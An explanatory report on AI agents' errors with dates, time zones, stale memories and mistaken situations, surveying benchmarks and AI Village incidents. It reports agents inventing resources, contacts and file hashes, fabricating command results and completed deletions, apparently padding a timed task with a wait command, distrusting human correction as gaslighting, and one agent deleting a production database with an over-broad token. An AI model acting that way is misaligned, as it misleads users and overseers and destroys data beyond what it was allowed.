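Some local times happen twice or not at all. On 1 November 2026, 01:30 occurs twice in New York, an hour apart, and under RFC 5545 it means the earlier one. On 14 March 2027, the clocks there jump from 02:00 to 03:00, so 02:30 doesn't exist, and under RFC 5545 it becomes 03:30. People rarely book calls for these hours, but developers often schedule automatic jobs then.

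All-day events have a date and no time. Under RFC 5545 and in Google Calendar, the end date is the first day after the event, so a conference on 3 and 4 November 2026 has an end date of `2026-11-05`. An agent that writes `2026-11-04` loses the second day. If the agent instead writes the conference as a timed event starting at midnight UTC on 3 November, it begins on the wrong day in New York, at 19:00 on Monday 2 November.

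### How often models get it right

In early 2025, the widely publicised study *Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) suggested that AI could not be trusted with a calendar. It tested seven models on pictures of calendars from ten different years, with six questions about each, such as the weekday of New Year's Day or the 153rd day of the year. OpenAI's o1 got 80% right, and the next best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 46.67%. The University of Edinburgh (2025) announced that even the best model got date calculations wrong a fifth of the time.

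An error rate of one fifth on 60 questions is 12 mistakes. The test also combined reading a picture with arithmetic, while a booking agent usually receives its dates as text. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models tested, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested text more directly, with a benchmark of 500 realistic questions about dates and time zones. GPT-5 Pro generated the questions, and three people checked them. The questions cover relative weekdays, clock changes, working days and conversions between zones, and an answer counts only if it matches the key exactly. Questions that depend on the current time supply it, so a missing date can't explain the errors. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, got 73.2% right, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 57.8%. The four open models with usable results scored between 10.2% and 28.0%.

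Many of the wrong answers were properly formatted. GPT-5-nano followed the required format 95.6% of the time, but about 22 in every 100 of its answers were properly formatted and wrong. Explaining the format more fully often improved the formatting without improving the dates. On a larger set of program-generated questions, the fuller explanation raised the share of Phi-4's answers that were properly formatted from 74.6% to 97.8%, while the Microsoft model's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

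Worked examples helped more. Two examples of the same type of question raised Gemini's score on the realistic set to 71.2%, and eight raised a small Qwen model's score from 10.2% to 51.8%. After training on 60,011 generated questions, four open models scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new questions from the same generator. The three with valid results on both sets scored only 36.6% to 45.2% on the realistic questions, probably because much of what they had learned was the generator's patterns.

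These scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 perform, because the researchers tested none of them. They gave the models no date tools and, where the model allowed it, limited each answer to 128 tokens, which left little room to work through the question. The answer key is also flawed, because it lists the same moment twice for 964 of the 1,134 questions about ambiguous times in the generated set, although that category was meant to test times with two possible meanings.

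Weekday arithmetic seems to be less of a problem for stronger models. *ProEvent* gave models a series of chats and asked them to keep the user's timetable up to date. GPT-5.1 did not make the weekday errors that Qwen3-32B made, but it got the whole timetable right in only 26.7% of cases, compared with 90.5% for people. It missed plans that the chats mentioned indirectly, and when a user dropped out of an event, it sometimes removed the user's name from the guest list but left the event in the user's timetable.

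Using software to handle dates may help a weaker model in the same way. *ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google Calendar agent built on GPT-4o mini that uses code libraries to parse dates and handle time zones. The agent carried out all 20 English test commands correctly, and 13 of 20 in Chinese. Across six languages, it created 29 of 30 events correctly but made only 20 of 30 edits correctly, partly because it sometimes translated event titles into English and then couldn't match them to later requests. Five commands of each type per language are too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers didn't test the agent without the libraries.

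The largest change is in tests of whole office tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reran a 2024 benchmark in which agents work with a simulated calendar, inbox and customer database. It has 690 tasks, such as booking half an hour with a colleague at the earliest free time tomorrow, and a program checks whether the databases end up in the correct state. The best agent in 2024 completed 43% of the tasks. In 2026 the best was Claude Fable 5, which completed 97.7%. Booking the wrong slot and changing the wrong event were among the main errors in 2024, and Styles and Miller report that the leading models no longer make them.

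The improvement is real but smaller than those two figures suggest, because the researchers had also corrected faults in the benchmark. GPT-4, the 2024 leader, scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one when both were scored the same way. One fault was that the answer key started "the last N days" a day too early. The tasks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

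Cheaper models still do much worse. GPT-5.4-nano completed 48.6% of the tasks and Mistral Small 4 completed 38.3%, so a business that picks a model for its price may still get errors that the best models no longer make. Even strong models can get day boundaries wrong. In one failure, the user wanted a meeting only if a colleague had overdue tasks. The agent counted two tasks due that same day as overdue and booked the meeting.

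Styles and Miller list no errors involving time zones or clock changes, and their simulated "today" is 30 November 2023, weeks after the autumn change. None of these studies reports how often a leading model using a calendar tool would put Dana's call at 14:00. *Agent-Diff* wouldn't count that error separately, because it puts all confusion over time in one category.

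## Time that passes during and between conversations

An agent can know today's date and still act on outdated information, as some did with the 6 May medical check-up in the experiment by Su and colleagues. The conversation about the booking takes place on 1 March 2026, and the agent's notes include reminders to fast beforehand, bring the confirmation form and go to bed early. The user needs those reminders on the evening of 5 May. When the user returns on 5 June, the unedited notes still describe the booking accurately, but the advice to fast and go to bed early is a month late.

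A stale record is a stored note or result that was once right but no longer describes the present. This one went stale because 6 May passed, so software that watches for edits or contradictions would not detect the problem. The note still shows when the appointment was, but not whether the user went, forgot, or moved it by phone. A good reply on 5 June leaves out the preparations for the check-up without assuming that it took place. It could suggest a quiet evening and ask whether the user went.

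Words such as "tomorrow" become misleading much sooner than dates do. If an agent's notes from 1 March include a plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow, "tomorrow" means 2 March, but an agent that reads the notes on 5 June can easily take it to mean 6 June. Storing the full date avoids this.

### The same question before and after the appointment

To study this situation, Su and colleagues wrote service conversations in Chinese about 14 kinds of event, including visa interviews, thesis defences and kindergarten admissions, and added five more kinds for part of the study. Every conversation leaves the agent with records of a booking, preparation notes, an unrelated invitation for another day, and the user's plan to rest tonight and carry on tomorrow. The user then comes back and asks how to spend the evening, given the information the agent already has.

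The researchers gave the agent a virtual clock, a tool that returns whatever time they choose. They set it to 15 days or one day before the event, or 30 or 120 days after it. They kept the history and the question the same, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the date.

The researchers also tested five ways for the agent to learn the time. In the first, basic version, the request left out the date, and the agent had to call the clock. In the second, the software wrote the current date into the request. In the third, it inserted a clock reading before the model started. In the fourth, it inserted a note with today's date, the date of the event and whether that date had passed. In the fifth, the user asked for advice as of a named date.

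Five models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, qwen3-vl-plus and hy3) produced 940 responses. All but qwen3-vl-plus showed their reasoning. Another language model judged the answers with no information about how the agent had obtained the time. A second judge from a different model family checked part of the set. In 366 of 379 answers, it agreed with the first judge about whether the agent treated the event as still to come.

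The four models with visible reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 cases when the request left out the date, but in only 30 of 168 when it included the date. They could evidently detect that the question depended on the date and look it up when needed. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, called the clock once in 42 attempts.

Looking up the date often made no difference to the advice. Of the 92 answers that followed a clock call after the event date and that the judge could classify, 42 still treated the event as upcoming, compared with 31 of 32 answers without a clock call. In a separate test with both dates written out, the four reasoning models each got at least 69 of 70 questions right, including ones about whether a date had passed, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the errors.

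The mistake usually happened late, between a model's reasoning and its answer. In the versions that gave the agent the current time but didn't state that the event was over, the models noted that the date had passed in 342 of the 346 answers with visible reasoning. But 116 answers contradicted this reasoning: 58 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 53 from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and five from hy3. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave no such answers in 84 attempts.

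After calling the clock, DeepSeek's V4-Flash treated a past event as upcoming in 20 of 24 answers, while V4.1-Flash did so in none of 21. On the check-up, V4.1-Flash dropped the old plan and asked which coming event the user had in mind. The study doesn't establish what changed between the releases, but it shows that not all current models have this failure and that a developer might remove or reintroduce it by switching models.

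When the software inserted the clock reading, the models made the mistake more often after a longer absence, treating the event as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that the models interpret "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes relative to the day of the new question. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the mistake was more common after four months than after one.

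### Supplying the date and supplying the conclusion

Each remedy reduced the error, but by very different amounts. The table compares answers given after the event date, first with the date left out of the request and then with the remedy. The starting numbers vary slightly because a pair counts only if the judge could classify both answers.

| Model | Date written into the request | Clock reading inserted | Note that the event date has passed |
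|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 → 11 of 23 | 21 → 19 of 25 | 21 → 0 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 21 → 15 of 25 | 22 → 13 of 26 | 22 → 0 of 26 |
| hy3 | 5 → 1 of 24 | 5 → 0 of 26 | 5 → 0 of 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 → 0 of 20 | 0 → 0 of 21 | 0 → 0 of 21 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 → 1 of 26 | 25 → 0 of 26 | 25 → 0 of 26 |
| All five | 71 → 28 of 118 | 73 → 32 of 124 | 73 → 0 of 123 |

The totals make the date line look more effective than it was for most of these models. More than half of the drop from 71 errors to 28 comes from qwen3-vl-plus. That model almost never called the clock, so it lacked the date until the software supplied it. For the other four models together, the date line cut errors from 46 to 27 out of 92. Inserting a clock reading hardly helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already calling the clock almost every time.

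The note that the event date had passed removed the error in every model. The models had nearly always worked out how the two dates relate in their reasoning, which doesn't fit well with Su and colleagues' conclusion that this step is the main bottleneck. It seems more likely that the note helped by putting the conclusion into the model's input and naming the event it applied to. Asking for advice as of a named date worked just as well, with no errors in 69 answers from after the event. Adding the note is easy because ordinary code can compare two dates.

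It also brought out another fault. In 102 of the 189 answers that followed the note, the wording suggested that the event had taken place. If the user missed the check-up, an agent that assumes it went ahead won't offer to help book another. The count comes from a search for certain words and includes hedged phrases, so probably fewer answers made that assumption. A developer could add to the note that the outcome is unknown, though the study didn't test that.

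The study tested only advice in synthetic Chinese conversations, and it covers few model families. Four of the five models come from DeepSeek and Qwen, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The test may also have made the error unusually likely, because the question included an instruction to draw on what the agent already knew, and the records contained a ready-made plan for "tonight".

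### Deciding when to look again

The check-up note became misleading at a known moment, but many facts an agent collects have no known expiry date. If a receptionist agent looks up a clinic's free slots at nine and the caller rings back at noon to take the four o'clock slot, the earlier result may be out of date, so the agent has to decide whether to look again.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested how well models make this decision. They call an agent's failure to account for the time between messages "temporal blindness". Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 dialogues in 76 scenarios, which range from published regulations that rarely change to stock prices that change within seconds. Each dialogue ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier result. In some, the user asks whether a booking is still in place or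 retries something that failed earlier.

Each dialogue comes with a short, a medium and a long gap before the last question. The lengths depend on the subject, averaging three minutes, three hours and three days for reservations, while the longest gap for regulations averages three months. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer at once. Of 5,592 cases, the researchers kept the 3,016 in which the judges clearly preferred one or the other.

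The score gives equal weight to two rates:

score = ½ × (share of "look again" cases where the model looked + share of "answer now" cases where it did not)

A model that always looks again gets 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%. A model that never looks again also scores 50%, and one that decides at random scores 50% on average.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, as expected when nothing showed how long the gap was. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models looked things up more often with timestamps, even where people thought it unnecessary. They also repeated lookups more often in longer conversations, whether the gap was minutes or days, as if they judged a result's age by the number of messages since.

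Writing out the gap, as in "2 minutes passed", improved the scores of a few models by no more than 4 points and did nothing for most. A model told that three hours have passed still has to determine whether that matters for a clinic's diary. The note about the past check-up, which succeeded completely, did not require that step.

Su and colleagues found that their models almost always mentioned in their reasoning that the date had passed, while the Qwen3 models in TicToc included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts. The Qwen3 models were older and mostly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. The questions also differed, because planning "tonight" requires knowing the date, whereas a question about a free slot seems answerable from the list already in the conversation.

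A general reminder in the prompt that the environment may change and that time has passed had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to look again considerably improved the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models.

Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one people preferred. They trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26, which covered subjects not in the training set. They report very large gains for all five.

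TicToc measures agreement with people's preferences, which differs slightly from making good bookings. Its score treats checking a calendar unnecessarily and trusting an old list of slots as equal mistakes. But an unnecessary check usually takes about a second, while trusting an old list can give two patients the same appointment, so a booking agent would do better to check too often. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of 2026 may exceed the 65% ceiling.

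Another experiment suggests that training teaches a model to follow the time it receives, whether or not that time is right. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, trained a small Qwen model to choose actions such as refreshing expired data or ending an idle session. When they fed the elapsed time into the model's internal activations as a number, it chose correctly in 93.1% of cases. When they swapped in elapsed times from other cases, accuracy fell to 33.2% because the model followed the wrong times. A version trained with the time written in its prompt reached 98.9%. Even so, the researchers recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks because it is more reliable and easier to inspect.

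### How long the agent has been working

Time also passes while an agent works. If someone asks it to spend half an hour on a set of slides and send them to Dana before three, the agent needs to estimate how long the work will take and keep track of how long it has already taken.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, all recent models, on 222 tasks ranging from short science questions to programming projects lasting hours. When the models were asked beforehand how long a task would take them, each model's median estimate was 15 minutes. The actual median was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Estimates for individual tasks were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

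Keeping to a requested time was a separate skill. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Astra didn't always work for the full time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait.

The models could usually tell afterwards how long a task had taken if the record of their work contained timestamps and other clues. Sol's estimates were typically off by 7%. When the researchers removed those clues, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by a factor of about 2.6. Short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. The agents seem to have inferred the elapsed time from their context rather than sensed it.

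Older models did worse on a smaller test. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's forecasts of how long 68 tasks would take were typically six times too long, and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Most of the tasks took seconds, but the models guessed durations more typical of a person. On longer work with tools, models could underestimate instead. GPT-4o reported 30 seconds for tasks that had run for ten minutes.

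### When a later event makes a memory wrong

Some records go stale because the user's life changes. The user may mention the change without connecting it to anything the agent has stored. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who cycles to work and later tells the assistant about a broken leg. The user never mentions the commute again, but planning for them to cycle next week would be a mistake.

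The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each hidden in a long history of unrelated conversations. Each scenario has three separate questions: a direct question about whether the old information is still true, a question that assumes it is, and an everyday request whose answer depends on the change. For the cyclist, these might be whether the user still cycles to work, how to maintain a bike the user rides every day, and how to commute this week.

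Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall among the existing systems, at 55.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as signs that the user had moved house, Gemini recognised the change in 92% of direct questions and handled 71% of everyday requests correctly. But when the question assumed that the old information was still true, it objected only 30% of the time. Calendar requests often contain such assumptions. For example, a user who types "remind me to fast before the check-up" assumes that the check-up is still ahead.

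Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later complains of dry heat and a scorpion in a boot, and the model is expected to infer that the user no longer lives there. But the user might be on holiday, so asking would be more sensible than silently replacing the address. A calendar agent that moved someone's appointments based on this clue alone would do more harm than one that missed it.

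Adding a separate memory system didn't solve the problem. Chao and colleagues tested five, all running on GPT-4o mini, and the best reached 17.8%. That system often found the new information, but when storing it, marked only 3.3% of the related old entries as needing an update. The researchers then built a prototype, CUPMem, that decides which old memories to retire whenever new information arrives. It reached 68.0% on the same model, mostly because it was much better at rejecting outdated assumptions, but it still handled fewer than half of the everyday requests correctly.

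Leaving an old fact next to its correction can cause errors even when the correction is explicit. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the smaller model and 87.8% for the larger, and every error repeated the outdated version.

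The effect may be weaker for appointments. In this test the outdated fact was often true in reality and the correction invented, such as a new author for *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models may have been relying on what they learned in training. Training does not teach a model the date of a particular user's check-up. If the user moves a check-up from 6 May to 20 May and the agent's notes keep both dates, marking the first as replaced is an easy way to avoid the risk. *PACMI* (2026), a proposed system for managing agents' memories, keeps outdated entries as history so that the agent can use them to answer questions about the past but not to make decisions. For anything in a live calendar, reading the calendar again is safer than relying on the notes.

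### Testing with a virtual clock

Most of these failures don't appear in an ordinary test, because the developer books an appointment and checks the result within a few minutes. With a virtual clock, the developer can save the conversation, move the time forward a month and ask the next question immediately. A benchmark with a fixed date, like the office tasks that Styles and Miller reran, can't test what happens when a user returns after a break.

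The developer should ask the same question before and after the appointment, because an agent that never helps anyone prepare would pass the test on 5 June but fail on 5 May. Su and colleagues also tested models one day before the event, and the models correctly treated the event as upcoming in every answer that the judge could classify. The test also has to examine the answer itself, or the calendar entry if the agent writes one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have scored very well on a test that checked only whether it called the clock.

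A test that changes the clock has to change every source of time to match, including the timestamps on messages and stored events. If the clock tool returns 5 June but the date line in the instructions still comes from the real server, the agent receives two dates, and the test itself may cause its mistakes. Setting the clock far ahead can also cause problems, because some models have treated dates well after their training cutoff as wrong.

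One run per case isn't enough. Su and colleagues repeated 48 of their cases, for a total of 187 runs. The judge's verdict on whether the agent treated the event as upcoming stayed the same in only 35 cases. In the other 13, a developer who ran the test once could have seen either result.

A virtual clock can also test whether an agent remembers to do something later. *PM-Bench* (2026) adapts a psychological test of human memory into a simulated week in which the agent has to carry out tasks at the right time while busy with something else. The benchmark reschedules or cancels some tasks during the week, so the agent also has to avoid acting on the old plan.

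## Mistaking the account, the system or the situation

An agent with a correct clock can still be wrong about the account, system or situation it is working in. It may write to a shared calendar when the user meant a private one, change a customer database that it takes for a test copy, or make plans that depend on money nobody gave it. A developer can supply the date in one line, but these facts are harder to establish. The account depends on which login the software is using, the current folder depends on earlier commands, and a screenshot shows only part of the situation.

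Many examples of such mistakes come from the AI Village, a project that AI Digest has run in public since 2 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer with internet access and a Google account for email and documents, and the agents talk to one another in a group chat. The staff give them a new goal every few weeks. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, counted 27 agents working eight hours a day.

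AI Digest publishes staff reports and summaries written by Claude models, with a warning that the summaries may be inaccurate. The summaries are useful for finding incidents but less reliable on details. For example, the staff counted 23 guests at the event described next, while the summary gives about 25.

### A budget, a phone and 93 contacts

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 took on the search for a venue and, according to AI Digest, made up a budget for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500, more than o3's made-up budget. o3 also insisted that it could phone venues for the team, although it had no phone.

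Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, so it made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. With the right name and no contacts, the file could easily look like a list that someone had lost. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts, while several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed.

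AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), one of the AI-written summaries, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a file that doesn't exist can't have one. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Two days before the event, the agents thought nobody had signed up, but Opus 4 opened the sign-up form and found eight replies, so they did have some real contacts.

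In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest suggests how o3 may have come to rely on things it had made up. The model started with an empty memory, got stuck while opening a Twitter account, and wrote down an invented name and password as placeholders. When an agent later shortens its notes, the remark that a detail is invented can disappear while the detail stays. The staff found that o3 did this far more often than the other models in the Village. The 93 contacts may also have started as a placeholder, but Tekofsky doesn't trace them back to one.

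### How one agent's mistake reaches the others

An agent in the Village starts each session with its goal, the recent chat and its own memory file. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to the file. When the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Kozobarich points out that summarizing tends to keep conclusions and lose the doubts about them. "o3 mentioned a list, but I haven't seen it" could become "93-person list, location unknown", which the agent would treat as established in the next session.

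o3 mentioned the mailing list in the chat, and the other agents saved it to their memories. An agent that asked the other three for confirmation could then have got it from all of them, although o3 was the only source. A member of staff eventually told the agents that one of them had hallucinated the information and the rest had recorded it.

Agreement between agents is weak evidence unless they have checked separately. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts and had twenty researchers test them for two weeks. Kozobarich discusses one case in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them, but treated their agreement as a second check even though both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have controlled.

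A false belief can also grow as agents repeat it. In October 2025, Claude agents emailed charities about a website they had built to help people find out which benefits they could claim. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned them down in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the website, and called this "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the claim grew until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the website globally.

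Opus 4.1 had received one of the rejections itself. Tekofsky found both the rejection and Sonnet's claim in Opus 4.1's memory, which the software included in every prompt. Like the models in the check-up experiment, Opus 4.1 had the correct information but did not use it. Across this campaign and a later one, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

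Correcting a belief takes longer once agents have copied it into shared documents. For about a year, the Village's agents believed that only administrators could turn on GitHub Pages, a service that publishes websites from stored code. According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found out in February 2026 that whoever created a project could do it. Opus 4.6 had written a handbook for the Village the day before and had to correct the mistake in 18 of the handbook's files. Sonnet 4.5 needed seven attempts to submit a correction to one section.

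People's corrections don't always help either. Kozobarich describes agents that had spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When the staff told them this, the agents thought they were being gaslit, because their logs showed that they had searched for the document and discussed it. The logs accurately recorded the search, but they weren't evidence that the document existed. Another agent later wrote a history of the Village that described this as the moment the agents chose to trust their shared experience over the people in charge.

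A memory entry would be safer if it recorded where the claim came from and whether anyone had checked it. For example, "o3 says there is a list of 93 people; no file found" is hardly longer than the claim alone, and it gives the next session a reason to doubt that the list exists.

### Whose messages, and which copy of a file

Agents can lose track of which actions are their own. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of the Village in November 2025, describes Claude Opus 4.5 answering comments on its blog a second time without realising that it had already replied. Claude Haiku 4.5 published a post introducing itself as new to the Village, although it had been there for a month. The post looked like a copy of one by Opus 4.5, which was new. The two models' names differ by only one word, and a model has no memory of its past actions beyond the text it receives.

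In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 mistook its own messages for a hacker's. floomf2653 reconstructs the episode from the Village's recordings in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*. Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on Manifold, a website for betting on future events, and Opus 4.5 was passing messages between it and other users. One user wanted Opus 4.6 to send everything it had to the lender. Opus 4.5 passed this on to a second user, but never told that user that Opus 4.6 had refused.

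The next day, Opus 4.5 opened that conversation, saw its own message about sending money to the lender, and suspected that someone had broken into its account. By then, another agent, GLM-5.2, had described the requests for repayment as a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign", and the agents had saved this description to memory, although Opus 4.5's message contradicted it. When Opus 4.5 reported the supposed break-in, GLM-5.2 accepted it as further proof of the campaign. This is one observer's reading of the recordings, but it explains why Opus 4.5 would find its own message suspicious.

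An agent that works in someone's inbox can have trouble telling which messages it sent, because the sent folder may contain messages from the owner, a human assistant and the agent, all under one name. A log of the agent's own tool calls would show which ones it sent, if the software gives it the log.

Checking from the wrong account can also be misleading. According to AI Digest, the agents lost two days to a Google Form in August 2025 because only o3 could open the link. A link that works for the account that made a file may not work for anyone else, so o3's successful test didn't show that guests could use the form.

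Agents can also mistake one copy of a file for another. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) reports that o3 edited a file in a duplicate folder nested inside the real one. The edits succeeded but never reached the project the agents were trying to fix. The repair took nine days and more than 17 failed runs, though the file also had several other faults.

During the same goal, the agents noticed they were seeing different files and histories for the same project. One of them counted eight versions among 11 agents, and some wrote blog posts about living in a "Divergent Reality". Much of this may have happened simply because each agent had its own computer, and a copy of a code project stays as it is until someone updates it.

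### Live systems and test copies

Software companies usually keep at least two copies of a system. Customers use the production copy, and developers test changes on another, often called staging. The copies are alike by design, so the same command works on both, and sometimes only a name or an identifier in a settings file distinguishes them. An agent that mistakes production for staging can destroy live data with a command that would have been harmless there.

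On 24 April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a public post. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in staging when it tried to fix a problem with its login details on its own. It found an access token that was intended for a limited purpose but carried broad permissions at Railway, the company that hosted the data. With one call, the agent deleted a storage volume that held both the production data and its backups.

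Crane wrote that this took nine seconds. The most recent backup stored elsewhere was months old, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental firms couldn't find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars.

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. If that explanation is right, the agent knew which environment it had been working in but was wrong about what the deletion would affect. Adding "you are in staging" to the prompt would not have prevented this mistake and might have encouraged it.

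The model wrote its explanation after Crane confronted it, so the explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Business Today also reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", which seems to conflict with the agent's statement that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane's description of the token and the volume is more useful because it can be checked against the hosting company's records.

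A stronger model made a similar mistake three months later. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a database after mistaking a production system for a test system. The title quotes the model and translates as "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups saved only part of the data.

People who set up a test can also fail to separate test systems from live ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during evaluations because of a misconfiguration. The misconfiguration alone doesn't show whether the models mistook those systems for part of the test.

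Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that early agents occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person. By the end of 2025, agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct date in its reasoning and then added "in this simulation". Its email account was real, and an agent that thinks otherwise may see little harm in sending or deleting a message. Tekofsky doesn't link this assumption to any particular damage.

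### Screens, empty results and broken tools

An agent that uses a computer through its screen receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click at a chosen point. If the click lands just beside a button, the next screenshot looks the same, and the agent has to decide whether it missed or the website is broken.

Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to blame the website for its own mistakes. During a competition to run online shops, it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept misclicking. It recorded these failures in its memory as software faults, so it expected the next failed click to be a fault too. In September 2025, the agents spent much of a debating week documenting bugs. AI Digest reported that 48% of these bugs couldn't be reproduced. Many of those were probably the agents' own mistakes, since other agents or people could use the same pages without trouble.

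Tool results can be just as misleading. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026), an AI-written summary covering July to November, describes DeepSeek-V3.2 reporting that its crops had vanished from an online farming game. The agent's code had looked for them under the label "fields", but the game stored them under "tiles". The agent withdrew the report after 12 minutes. The dental receptionist that invented free slots was also working from a nearly empty result.

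A tool can also return incomplete data. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was betting on Manifold, reported an overnight gain of about 88 in play money. The feed it had used listed only payouts, so 20 bets that had paid nothing were missing. Four minutes later, after a full check, the agent revised the result to a loss of 98.

When a command fails without an error message, the agent may report work that never happened. In September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have posted seven comments to software project maintainers. Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found none of the comments. DeepSeek-V3.2's command tool had stopped working, and the agent had been making up the results of its commands. Its score for its own performance then fell from 98.2 to about 30.

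Shapira and colleagues found similar false reports in their two-week test, including claims by agents that they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it tried to protect a secret by disabling its email program, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Disabling the program stops the agent from reading its mail but doesn't remove messages from the server.

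### The same task a year later

In June 2026 the Village's agents organised another event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), another AI-written summary, describes a much better-run project. The main agents were Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6, and Claude Fable 5 joined them a day later. They had a venue within hours.

They also had far less reason to invent anything, because the staff gave them a $1,000 budget and a week of help from Larissa Schiavo, an experienced organiser. She offered them two venues and signed the rental agreement. The agents in 2025 had to look for a venue with no money and no phone. A fair test of whether newer models make up resources would give them the same task under those conditions.

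The agents still made mistakes about the event, but they caught some of them early. Their material gave the venue's address as 29th Street instead of 26th, and Opus 4.8 noticed before the error spread to every flyer. Fable 5 then went through everything as "Sam", an imaginary guest who was shy, not technical and unlikely to ask for help. It found that the schedule sign showed outdated times, and the agents corrected it the same day. This was a sensible check because a guest would have only the sign to go by.

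On the night, a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera and asked what it was. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 as a blank white rectangle. All three answered confidently, so only their disagreement showed that something was wrong. With a single agent, there would have been no sign of the error.

Dates and addresses remained a problem in other work in 2026. In February the agents recruited volunteers to clean up a park in the Bronx. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that their documents gave the address of a different park three miles away, and that Gemini 3 Pro discovered the error the day before the goal ended. On the last day, the agents had to correct the date in the volunteers' calendar file again.

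The agents also misdated their own history. When they compiled a log of the Village's past that month, they placed many events in January 2025, months before the project began. They eventually used the numbered days in the Village's records to work out the dates:

date of day N = 2 April 2025 + (N − 1) days

The formula gives 18 June 2025 for Day 78, which is the date of the first event. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it to correct 289 entries in one pass. The agents then believed every date was correct, until GPT-5.2 found five days with conflicting dates. The conflicts included discussions dated before the event they were about.

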